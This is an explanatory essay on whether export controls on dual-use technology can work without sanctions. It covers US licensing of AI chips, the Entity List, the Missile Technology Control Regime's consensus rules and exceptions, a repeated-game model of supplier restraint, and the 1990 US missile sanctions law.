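# Can Export Controls on Dual-Use Technology Be Enforced Without Sanctions? The Missile Technology Control Regime and AI Chips

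## Export control regimes and three kinds of penalty

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. They cover weapons and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that grinds parts for car engines can also grind parts for missiles. A buyer refused by one country can often turn to another, so supplier states coordinate, mostly through export control regimes. These are informal groups that agree on what to control and leave each member to apply the controls through its own law. The clearest case is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987, which is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties. The United States added its own sanctions in 1990. The same problem has since come up with AI chips, the advanced processors that data centres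 use to train and run AI models.

Whether governments can enforce controls like these without sanctions depends on how the controls work from day to day and on what counts as a sanction.

### One licence application

A server maker in California that wants to sell AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia starts with the control list, the government's catalogue of items that may need a licence. Advanced chips fall under entry 3A090.a. If the company is unsure, it can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices dual-use exports, and BIS must answer within 14 days. Whether the company needs a licence also depends on the destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers of such chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three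 other countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, with an exemption for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

In its application, the company lists the chips' specifications, quantity and value. It also names the end user, states who owns it and what business it is in, and explains how the chips will be used, often with a certificate signed by the buyer. The company submits contracts and data sheets as supporting documents, according to the National Law Review.

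Under BIS's *Part 750*, the section of the US regulations on licence applications, officials then weigh the item, the end use, the reliability of every party and any intelligence they have. Within nine days they must approve the application, give notice that they intend to deny it, go back to the applicant, or refer the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation. They must cite a legal basis for recommending denial, and any department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President. BIS must decide or send the case to the President within 90 days, not counting time when the applicant is answering questions or US officials are checking on the buyer.

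If BIS plans to deny an application, it tells the company why and what changes might allow the sale. The company has 20 days to respond, and it can appeal once the denial is final. An approval covers only the item, use and parties in the application, and it is void from the start if the applicant lied. This last rule matters a great deal because BIS bases its decisions mostly on paperwork. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists about 30,500 applications for 2025 and 54 completed pre-shipment checks on buyers for the fiscal year.

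Denials are rare. Marine Link reported that BIS denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put approvals that year at 85 percent. Most of the rest presumably went back to applicants without a decision, as the rules allow. The denial rate probably understates the effect of the controls, since few companies will spend months applying for a license they don't expect to get. BIS also signals its answer in advance through its review policy. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that for some advanced chips, that policy changed in January 2026 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

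Long licensing delays can have some of the same effect as refusals. BIS puts its average processing time in 2025 at 62 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed US technology exporters in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, and more than half of those answering reported averages above 180 days. Both figures can be right, because the BIS average covers all applications, while about two-thirds of the 31 substantive responses to CSIS came from the semiconductor industry. CSIS also gathered its responses through industry associations with a stake in the matter. Several respondents said that applications for China seemed to sit at the final stage awaiting guidance from BIS's leadership. An exporter in that position cannot make the sale for now and has no denial to appeal.

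### What a regime adds to national law

All of this happens under one country's law, which is its weakness. In the CSIS survey, 88 percent of respondents said that foreign competitors make comparable products. Exporters have an interest in saying so, but where it is true, the home firm loses a sale when a license is refused, while the buyer is only briefly delayed.

Regimes exist to close that gap. Members agree on a common list and common grounds for refusal, and they share information about new technology. In some regimes, they also tell one another when they have refused a sale and accept a no-undercut rule, which is a promise to consult a member that has refused a sale before approving the same sale. The regime does not review the Californian company's application. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it takes no collective decisions on licences and that each government decides for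 itself.

There are four such regimes:

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from 1975 and has 48 participating governments, covers nuclear material and equipment as well as dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme.
- The Australia Group, founded in 1985, covers goods useful for chemical and biological weapons, and its participants take on no legally binding obligations.
- The MTCR, now with 35 members, covers missiles and drones that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, together with the technology for making them.
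- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed the Cold War body CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, and its members apply it at their own discretion.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta point out in a 2026 backgrounder for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that many states outside the regimes also use the lists, and that the European Union builds its common export law on them. Because the regimes work by consensus, a single member can block updates to the lists. Bromley and Maletta describe Russia, a member of all but the Australia Group, as using its veto to keep new items off them.

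UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) binds every state, whether or not it belongs to a regime. Adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it requires all states to maintain effective controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, to set up controls on end users, and to enforce "appropriate criminal or civil penalties" against violators. It only "calls upon" states to develop control lists when necessary. The resolution set up a committee to receive national reports, but it names no penalty for a government that does nothing.

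The resolution also covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and related materials. A missile guidance part clearly falls within that scope, but it is less clear that an AI chip does. Related materials include equipment on a national control list that someone could use to design such weapons, so one can argue that a listed chip qualifies. Nobody could use the resolution to stop a sale of chips for conventional military planning or surveillance.

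### Three things that "sanctions" can mean

Resolution 1540 demands domestic penalties, which are fines, prison terms or losses of export rights that a state imposes on those under its own law. BIS counted about $324 million in such penalties in the United States in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions in fiscal 2025. Some of those convicted had sent guns to Mexico, which has little to do with advanced technology. But they also include Stanislav Romanyuk, who received 33 months in prison for a money-laundering conspiracy in a case about a jig grinder, a high-precision machine tool, bound for Russia.

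If "sanctions" includes penalties of this kind, export controls on dual-use technology cannot be enforced without sanctions. A licensing system depends on what exporters report. If a false end-use statement carries no penalty, honest firms lose business to dishonest ones, and complying with the control list becomes optional in practice. This is also true under the MTCR, which has no penalties of its own but asks its members to apply its guidelines through national law, which provides for fines and prison terms.

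A foreign-firm sanction is a measure one state takes against a company or person abroad, such as denying them licences, contracts, imports or banking. The United States uses such sanctions most, but other states use them too. In April 2025 China put 11 US entities on its "unreliable entity list", which barred them from trading with China and making new investments there (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). That month it also banned exports of dual-use items to 16 US entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Both measures are now suspended under an understanding from trade talks with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspensions by two months.

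It is less clear whether a control needs sanctions of this kind. They matter where an honest exporter sells to a dishonest buyer, or where a foreign supplier sells what a domestic firm may not, because domestic courts can seldom reach the buyer or the supplier. Their effect depends on whether the foreign firm needs something that the sanctioning state can withhold. Unlike domestic penalties, they can also lead the other state to impose sanctions of its own, which it can then offer to lift in exchange for concessions.

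A state sanction penalizes a whole country, either for its own conduct or for tolerating violations. Arms embargoes are a familiar form. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counts 14 UN and 22 EU embargoes in force during 2025, the year the UN embargo on Iran was reinstated. It also reports clear evidence of arms reaching embargoed destinations in Libya and Yemen, and of North Korea sending banned exports to Russia. An embargo still relies on each government to stop its own exporters, and some governments are unwilling to do so.

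State sanctions address cases in which a government itself approves a harmful sale, so the exporter has not broken its own country's law and the buyer has not lied to anyone. Other states can persuade that government, offer it something in return for stopping the sale, or punish it. The MTCR as an institution can only persuade, and it has operated this way since 1987, so a regime can at least exist without state sanctions. It is harder to say whether such a regime can hold back a determined supplier.

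### The Entity List, a borderline case

The Entity List, the best-known US instrument against foreign companies, does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is BIS's register of foreign parties to whom exporters may send US-controlled items only with a licence, and applications usually face a presumption of denial. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons programmes. Legally, it is still an export restriction. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explains that American companies may have other dealings with a listed firm, though BIS treats any such transaction as a red flag, and that bank transfers are not in themselves illegal.

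In practice, the Entity List works as a sanction on foreign firms. It names no US persons. A foreign company can be listed without having broken any US export rule if officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy judge its activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Bromley and Maletta describe the traditional distinction: export controls apply to all recipients, while trade sanctions single out a state or end user to change its behaviour. The Entity List belongs with sanctions because it singles out end users, but its purpose is mixed, since often the aim is simply to keep the technology from them.

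The effects of listing also look like those of a sanction. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) compared listed and unlisted Chinese firms between 2012 and 2024, using differences in listing dates to isolate the effect. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the firms shrank but on average stayed in business. The economists also note that the US government has used the list where broad sanctions like those on Iran could be too escalatory.

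The researchers acknowledge that their data do not show whether listed firms set up new companies to work around the listing, so some of the lost revenue may have moved to such companies. A listing does not automatically extend to a separately incorporated subsidiary or sister company. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover certain affiliates, but that rule is suspended until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

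A listing's effect also depends on how many licences BIS grants despite it. In its annual report, which is openly hostile to the previous administration, BIS says that officials under President Biden granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, and that it granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. A listing is a sanction on foreigners, but it works only because American sellers fear the domestic penalty for violating it. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million for supplying chip-design tools to listed parties in China. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for $252 million, the legal maximum, over chip-making equipment exported to a listed firm.

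### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that people follow the rules, while effectiveness means that the target gets less of the technology or gets it later. Either can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse.

Before 1992, compliance with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines did not make them effective. The guidelines covered items made specially for nuclear use. Iraq (which the group does not name) had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, largely by buying unlisted dual-use goods and using them to build listed items. Penalties would not have helped, because suppliers could sell those goods without breaching the guidelines. The longer list that the group adopted in 1992 did help.

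The MTCR may have slowed missile programmes even though many of its members neglected its reporting rules. Members are supposed to notify one another when they deny an export. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 finding by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that 65 percent of members were not reporting denials on time. It also credits the regime with hindering missile programmes in eight countries, including Argentina, Egypt and South Africa. That credit is only weak evidence that the regime worked, and reporting a denial late is a much smaller failing than making a forbidden sale.

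### Why AI chips count as dual-use

The case for controlling AI chips rests on the fact that the commercial product and the militarily useful one are the same object. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) gives the US rationale: advanced semiconductors could help China develop military systems that run on AI. An earlier report, GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), relays a wider set of worries from BIS. As MeriTalk quotes it, China could use such chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. Yet the ordinary customers are businesses, and the US government wants to sell to them. When BIS announced its November 2026 chip rule, BIS (2026) promised in a single sentence to promote American technology worldwide "for legitimate commercial purposes" and to keep it from uses that threaten national security. (US documents since September 2026 write "super intelligence", or SI,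 where they used to write AI.)

The end use of a chip is unusually hard to establish. An inspector can visit the workshop where a jig grinder stands and look at the parts it makes, but a data centre can rent the same processor to a bank and then to a weapons laboratory, and neither customer has to be in the country where the chip is. The Malaysian operator in the example could describe its building and its owners truthfully and still not know what its customers will compute next year. The November rule therefore requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is.

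## How the missile regime works without penalties

The MTCR's founders faced a dual-use problem much like the one AI chips pose. A rocket that puts a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead, and most of the parts are the same. The founders decided to control rockets by what the hardware can do, whatever the buyer intends, and to let the seller's government decide on each sale.

### What members promise

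Under the MTCR's published guidelines, each member government requires a licence for everything on a common list, called the annex, and considers applications case by case. Officials look at the buyer country's missile and space programmes and at how much the item would add to a system for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members treat the annex's two categories very differently.

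Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, along with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members promise a "strong presumption to deny" any such export regardless of its purpose, so a satellite launcher gets the same treatment as a ballistic missile. A government may make exceptions only on "rare occasions", and must then obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government and take responsibility for how the buyer uses the item.

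The only exports the guidelines forbid outright are factories for making Category I systems. Speier (1997), who had spent ten years in the US government working on the regime's rules, explained in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* that it makes no sense for a non-proliferation regime to create new suppliers.

The figures of 500 kg and 300 km come from a Pentagon working group that met on 3 June 1983. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* reprints Speier's account of the meeting. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre where it expected such missiles to spread. A launcher well behind the front there would need a range of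 about 300 km to hit targets well beyond it.

The group also wanted an accuracy limit of 10 km, because a missile that typically missed by more would do much less damage to a spread-out city with a 20-kiloton bomb. The definition of a complete system kept only payload and range. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range to the Soviet Scud missile instead. Speier was there and gives the more specific explanation, though a threshold that excluded the Scud would have been of little use.

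Category II is a much longer list of less sensitive and dual-use items, including propellants, structural materials, navigation instruments and test equipment. It also covers complete missiles that can reach 300 km, but only with a payload too light for Category I. Members have more freedom to export these items because the strong presumption of denial applies only if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2003 members have also had to maintain catch-all controls, which allow officials to require a licence for an unlisted item when they suspect such a use.

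In both categories, the guidelines leave the decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign judgement". If a government approves the export of a rocket engine that it should have refused, another member's diplomats may ask about it, since members consult bilaterally when questions arise, according to the MTCR. The exporting government may not give them a good answer. The regime provides for nothing more severe than this, even if a member exports an entire missile factory.

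### What happens after a refusal

France passes on the notices of denial that members are supposed to send one another, since 2006 or 2007 through a protected electronic system.

Suppose Germany refuses to sell a guidance component to a foreign company, which then approaches an Italian manufacturer. Under the no-undercut rule, Italy must consult Germany before approving the sale, but it need not follow Germany's advice. CSIS describes the rule as a promise to deny whatever another member has denied, but the regime's own text requires only consultation. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also tells exporters that the rule requires only consultation, and adds that it doesn't cover catch-all denials of items outside the annex, although many countries take these into account.

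GAO found that most members reported their denials late, which is serious because Italy cannot consult Germany about a refusal it hasn't heard of. A government that wanted the sale could also claim it didn't know about the refusal. Germany might not find out about the sale, because the guidelines ask members to exchange information only "as necessary and appropriate" and do not require them to report approvals. If Germany did find out, it could complain or stop consulting Italy in return.

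### Deciding everything by consensus

Each member can veto list updates and every other collective decision, including changes to the guidelines, the admission of new members and even the choice of chair (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, 2022).

The regime has no secretariat. In 1990 the members made France their permanent point of contact, and the French foreign ministry in Paris circulates documents and hosts meetings between the annual plenaries. The chair rotates among volunteers. In 2010–11 and 2018–19 nobody volunteered, which left the regime without a chair or a host for its plenary. The regime's past decisions, which serve as its rules of procedure, are confidential.

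No official or committee in the regime has the job of deciding whether a member has broken the guidelines. The members could make such a finding together only with the consent of the accused member. They could not expel that member either, because, as Speier told the Senate, the regime has no procedure for doing so.

The regime is more useful against smugglers. Licensing officers, customs officials and prosecutors from the member states meet to compare cases of illicit buying, and intelligence officers brief one another on foreign missile programmes. A confidential handbook lists the warning signs of a suspicious shipment and 24-hour contacts in every member state. These measures help a government stop exports it opposes, but they don't prevent exports it has approved.

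### Why the negotiators settled for a promise

The United States had already tried for a broader agreement. In talks with the Soviet Union in 1978 and 1979, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute" that all countries would restrict, but no agreement followed. When President Reagan ordered a new effort in November 1982, US officials approached their closest allies.

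The allies left out the Soviet Union, the largest exporter of complete missiles. The official explanation was that the allies should agree first and invite others later. Bowen (1997), in *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, considers it more likely that Washington expected the Soviet Union to be uninterested or hostile, since it gained both money and influence from its missile sales.

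The United States needed about 18 months to convince all its allies that controls on missile technology would fail unless they also covered space launchers. Such controls meant extending export law from munitions to ordinary industrial goods, and they threatened joint space projects and relations with developing countries. The seven governments announced the regime quietly in April 1987, partly because, according to CSIS, some members were still lukewarm and had a commercial interest in making more sales. Such governments will sign a statement of policy more readily than a treaty.

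Speier's account of the 1983 meeting suggests another reason why a promise seemed good enough. The working group did not expect to make missiles unobtainable. It proposed banning exports of complete missiles, the plants to make them and possibly major subsystems, so that a country would have to build its missiles from "smaller bits and pieces". Even if some banned exports got through, the agreement could still make building missiles slow and expensive.

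Some analysts blamed the regime's early failures on the lack of an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Bowen replies that such an intrusive agency was never realistic for a voluntary arrangement negotiated in secret. Inspectors would also have had little to enforce, because no treaty bans missiles, whereas the IAEA can inspect reactors because states have signed a treaty renouncing nuclear weapons. The MTCR also puts its obligations on sellers, so inspectors would have had to examine licensing files and aerospace plants in the seven founding countries, whose firms competed for the same customers.

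Vann Van Diepen led US work on the regime from 1991 to 2006. In a foreword to Speier's history of the negotiations, he writes that future arms control arrangements are much more likely to be non-binding "coalition-of-the-willing" mechanisms, like the regime, than formal treaties.

### The supplier's dilemma

A member that gives up a sale loses money and can't be sure another member won't take the order. According to game theory, it might still hold back because suppliers deal with one another repeatedly.

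Suppose two countries make the same rocket component, and a worrying buyer asks both for it every year. If both refuse, each gets a payoff of 3, mostly in security. If only one sells, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both sell, the price falls and the buyer builds the missile, so each gets only 1. If this happened only once, each country would do better by selling, whatever the other did, so both would end up with 1.

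Now let the game go on indefinitely, and let δ be the weight that a government gives to next year compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each country refuses the buyer as long as the other does. After any sale, both sell every year from then on. A country that always refuses gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

and a country that undercuts gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year:

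5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as undercutting when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year will refuse the sale, even though nobody can fine it.

A one-off penalty of 1 for undercutting reduces the first-year payoff from 5 to 4, and the threshold falls to (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. Undercutting brings an extra 2 in the first year, but a penalty half that size is enough to deter a noticeably less patient government, such as one facing an election or trying to rescue a failing aerospace firm.

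All of this assumes that the other country sees the sale. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability q. A country that undercuts once still gains an extra 2 now, but it loses 2 a year from next year onwards only if the sale is discovered. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q), or δ ≥ (2 − q)/(2 + q) if discovery also brings the penalty.

| Situation | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
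| Every sale comes to light, no penalty | 0.50 |
| Every sale comes to light, penalty of 1 | 0.33 |
| Half of sales come to light, no penalty | 0.67 |
| Half of sales come to light, penalty of 1 on discovery | 0.60 |
| Every sale comes to light, no penalty, but an outsider's sales reduce the value of restraint from 3 to 2 | 0.75 |

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain and removes most of the benefit of a penalty. A penalty lowers the threshold by 0.17 when every sale is discovered, but by only 0.07 when half are. A state that wants to punish undercutting therefore needs good intelligence.

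Suppliers outside the agreement do even more harm in this example. If China will sell the buyer a similar part, Italy's refusal provides less security, and the 3 may fall to 2. The outside supplier may also make undercutting less profitable, which has the opposite effect, so 0.75 is probably a little too high.

Adding members also makes the model's threat less believable. In the model, each country punishes a sale to a dangerous buyer by selling to the same buyer itself. That threat is barely believable between two rivals. In a regime of 35, carrying it out would mean 34 governments abandoning a policy that protects them because one had shipped some rocket motors. They would more likely complain and keep their own controls, and a government that expects only complaints has less reason to refuse a sale.

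A penalty aimed only at the seller avoids this problem. But the regime decides by consensus, so the seller could veto any penalty the regime proposed. Penalties therefore have to come from members acting on their own, as the United States has done under a 1990 law.

### Two explanations of good behaviour

The numbers in the game are invented, and nobody knows the value of δ for the French government. Scholars of international law and politics have disagreed since the 1990s about whether agreements between states need penalties.

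The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their agreements, because they negotiate terms that suit them and their officials find it easier to follow existing rules than to reopen the question every time. When states do fall short, they seldom do so deliberately. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the means to control what happens on its territory, or circumstances may have changed since the signing. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored clearer rules, technical help and persistent discussion over sanctions, which they regarded as costly and rarely effective.

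George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but thought this was because most agreements require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. In the supplier's game, if the payoff from undercutting were 3.2 instead of 5, a δ of only 0.09 would be enough to sustain restraint, so almost any government would comply. We couldn't infer from its compliance what it would do if the temptation were larger. They argued that the more an agreement requires states to give up, the stronger the punishment for breaking it must be.

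Complying with the MTCR requires much more of some members than of others. Iceland and Luxembourg have no rockets to sell and give up almost nothing. For France, Russia or the United States, the presumption of denial can mean losing a large contract. Counting the members that comply would mix these two groups, so cases where a member had something to lose are better tests.

### The firms behind Condor II

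One such case came to light within a year, in the winter of 1987–88, when many West European firms were found to be supplying technology and expertise to Condor II, an Argentine rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Several were based in countries that had just joined the MTCR. Argentina said the rocket was for launching satellites. According to Bowen, US intelligence revealed in July 1988 that the project's ultimate goal was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

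Much of this fits Chayes and Chayes's account. The regime was new, the goods were largely dual-use, and the customer had a civilian explanation. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland also helped Argentina, but neither country had joined the regime yet, so neither broke a promise. Even the United States, which had pushed hardest for the rules, struggled to apply them. In January 1989 a Pentagon official complained of spending two years trying to get the Commerce Department to control mixers for rocket propellant. That looks more like bureaucratic muddle than bad faith, though the Commerce Department also had to please exporters.

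Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for the European governments. They had argued about space launchers for 18 months and had agreed to control them because a satellite programme could conceal a missile. Bowen attributes the regime's early troubles largely to the members' failure to agree on how serious the missile threat was. A government that thinks the threat is small gains little from restraint and will not spend much on policing its own companies. It can formally keep its promise while letting the exports continue, which is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect.

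The Condor II case alone doesn't show whether persuasion or punishment stopped the missile, because the two came at almost the same time. At their first policy meeting, in Rome in September 1988, members stressed the need to restrain Condor II. Sweden joined the regime in 1991 and Switzerland in 1992, which closed the gap that their firms had used. Chayes and Chayes recommend these remedies. But in the same period the United States passed its sanctions law and put pressure on Argentina, which cancelled the missile.

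### Exceptions that members made for themselves

Weak administration is a less plausible explanation when a capable government approves a sale openly. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates with the Black Shaheen, an export version of their Storm Shadow cruise missile. US officials objected that it fell under Category I. The missile's published range and payload are near the threshold, so whether it does depends on how far a designer could trade one for the other. The sellers could also cite the regime's allowance for rare exceptions. The sale went ahead, and Saudi Arabia later acquired Storm Shadow too. The US sanctions law did not apply because it exempts exports that a member government has approved.

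The United States has made larger exceptions of its own, chiefly for drones. The regime's founders had included drones because a large one could carry a nuclear weapon. By the 2010s armies wanted them for surveillance and conventional strikes, and China, which is outside the regime, was selling them. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that the United States submitted a series of proposals, starting in 2017, to relax the guidelines for certain drones. The proposals failed to win consensus, and Brockmann and colleagues name Russia as the main opponent.

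In July 2020 the United States acted alone, announcing that it would treat a "carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to Category II. The Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk all fall below that speed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, defended the decision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) as a responsible way to implement the presumption of denial.

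In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports, including missiles, to certain partners. It kept the presumption of denial in principle and continued to rule out exports of production facilities. The Trump administration went further in September 2025. The State Department now reviews drone exports as it would fighter aircraft exports, which the MTCR has never covered. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes this as another unilateral reinterpretation of the regime's rules. Reuters (2025) reported that the change made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

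Close allies have benefited too. When South Korea joined in 2001, it agreed with Washington to limit ballistic missiles based on US technology to a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg. The United States raised the range limit to 800 km in 2012 and removed the last limits in 2021. That year it also agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry 500 kg for more than 1,000 km, which puts them well within Category I.

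These decisions fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better than Condor II did. The United States has ample capacity to control its exports and helped to write the rules. While few others sold large drones, it could refuse customers at little cost. Once China entered the market, refusals cost American firms business without keeping drones from the buyers, and the United States changed its reading of the guidelines. The ambiguity of a "strong presumption" let Washington do what it had already decided to do, rather than causing a misunderstanding.

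Chayes and Chayes could fairly answer that circumstances had changed, which is one of their explanations for lapses. CSIS argues that the drone rules had become self-defeating because they drove partners to Chinese suppliers, who attach fewer conditions on use, and encouraged new drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel. CSIS favours exporting more missiles to allies, so it is not a neutral source, but a rule that keeps out only the most careful seller is hard to defend. The United States also evidently still cared about appearing to comply. It spent three years seeking an amendment before it acted alone, and it gave fellow members presentations on why it considered the South Korean and Australian decisions consistent with the guidelines.

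The other members did little in response. Brockmann and colleagues found no member that had publicly questioned the decisions on South Korea and Australia, and they call the international reaction to the 2020 drone policy muted. Washington had announced that policy itself, so secrecy does not explain the reaction. The other members may have seen no danger in arming American allies, or they may not have thought it worth a quarrel with the United States. In either case, the retaliation that sustains restraint in the repeated game did not happen. Alberque and Wright warned in 2021 that such waivers and reinterpretations were probably the start of a broader move away from the presumption of denial, and US policy has since moved in that direction.

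### A member with a veto

Russia agreed to follow the guidelines in 1993, when it faced US sanctions over rocket technology for India, and became a full member in August 1995. By that November, guidance equipment salvaged from Russian submarine missiles had reached Iraq. Speier told the Senate that someone in Russia illegally exported eight Scud launchers and at least 24 missiles to Armenia in 1996. In 1997, Israeli officials reported that Russia was helping Iran build a missile with a range of about 2,000 km.

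Speier drew this record from public reports and could not vouch for all of it. Some of the exports may have taken place without the knowledge of the government, which had only recently emerged from the Soviet collapse. That would fit Chayes and Chayes's account. But a month after Russia joined, a Russian general told the press that Moscow would export nuclear and missile items to countries including Iran and Iraq if NATO expanded eastward. Better export offices would not have removed this threat to break the rules deliberately.

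Membership had meanwhile made Russia harder to deal with. According to Speier, a misbehaving member gains access to the information exchange, easier access to missile technology, protection from US sanctions and a veto. Since the other members could not expel Russia, Speier suggested that it might leave voluntarily until it was able and willing to follow the rules, but Russia stayed.

Russia has approved no applicant from the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, although at least nine more EU countries have applied. In 2008 it indicated support for admitting China and Kazakhstan, which the United States and others oppose because of weaknesses in the two countries' export controls. Other members have also used their vetoes in unrelated disputes. Turkey has blocked Cyprus for years, and Italy held up India's application because India had arrested two Italian servicemen.

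Russia was chairing the regime when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, in February 2022. The policy meeting due that April did not take place, and many members refused to join the chair's visits to other countries. The United States and the European Union banned almost all exports of dual-use goods to Russia. Their lists of banned goods include everything on the MTCR annex. Russia has an equal say in what goes on the annex, so it helps decide some of what the bans cover.

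The technical work suffered less. Engineers from the member states kept discussing new kinds of missile, and the October 2022 plenary adopted updates to the annex. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that members might use qualified majority voting for a few matters, such as choosing the chair, but under the present rules Russia would also have to agree to that change.

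## The penalties and rewards the United States added

On 5 November 1990, three and a half years after the regime began, the US Congress created a penalty that no other member country could veto.

### Why Congress acted and the president objected

Congress was especially concerned that firms from several member countries had helped build Condor II. According to Bowen, legislators wanted to give the regime "teeth", and missile control had strong support in both parties.

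President George H. W. Bush's administration fought the bill. Officials said they needed flexibility and had to balance competing national interests. A law requiring the president to punish a company for shipping missile parts would apply regardless of what else the president wanted from that company's government. Congress could treat missiles as a separate question because it did not have to conduct the rest of foreign policy.

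The administration also wanted stronger controls, but it chose controls on American exporters. In December 1990 it began requiring licences for any export to foreign projects that it had publicly named as missile or chemical and biological weapons concerns, whether or not the item was on the control list. The Commerce Department initially opposed the rule because it would not apply to foreign competitors.

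The administration had argued against sanctions and lost, but it soon used the new law to extract promises from Israel, China and Russia. By then Congress had added several exceptions to meet the administration's objections, and one of them determines what the law can do for the regime.

### How the law works

The law has two nearly identical halves. One deals mainly with arms (the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*) and the other with dual-use goods (the U.S. Code's *Missile proliferation control violations*).

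Before penalties apply, the president must determine that a foreign person knowingly traded in an item on the MTCR annex, or tried or helped to do so, and that the item contributed to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". The law sets no deadline for this finding. A missile here means a Category I system or something of similar capability, so a gyroscope from the Category II list counts only if it is destined for such a missile. Trading includes receiving, so the law can apply to buyers as well as sellers.

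Once the president has made the finding, penalties are compulsory and depend on the item:

- For a Category II item, the foreign person loses US government contracts for missile technology, and licences to receive such technology, for two years.
- For a Category I item, the foreign person loses all US government contracts and all licences for arms and controlled dual-use goods, for at least two years.
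- If the transfer substantially contributed to a missile, the United States also bans imports of the foreign person's products for at least two years.

These sanctions target foreign firms, but one clause can bring them close to sanctions on a state. Where officials may be unable to identify the government body responsible, the sanctioned "person" is defined as all of that government's missile work and all its activities that affect aircraft, electronics and space systems. The clause suits countries where the state owns the arms industry.

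The president can waive the penalties on the grounds that a waiver is essential to national security, but must first give Congress 45 working days' notice under the law's arms provisions or 20 under its dual-use provisions. The import ban does not cover existing contracts, spare parts or components that American manufacturers cannot do without.

The most important exception protects any export that an adherent's laws authorise, unless the exporter got permission by fraud. It also protects any export to an end user in an adherent country. Bowen explains that Congress exempted authorised exports because of worries about applying US law on other countries' territory. The law can therefore penalise a German firm that deceives the German government, but not one whose sale that government approves, as the British and French governments approved the Black Shaheen sale. In the supplier's game, Congress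 added a penalty for outsiders and smugglers but did not change each member's temptation to undercut the others.

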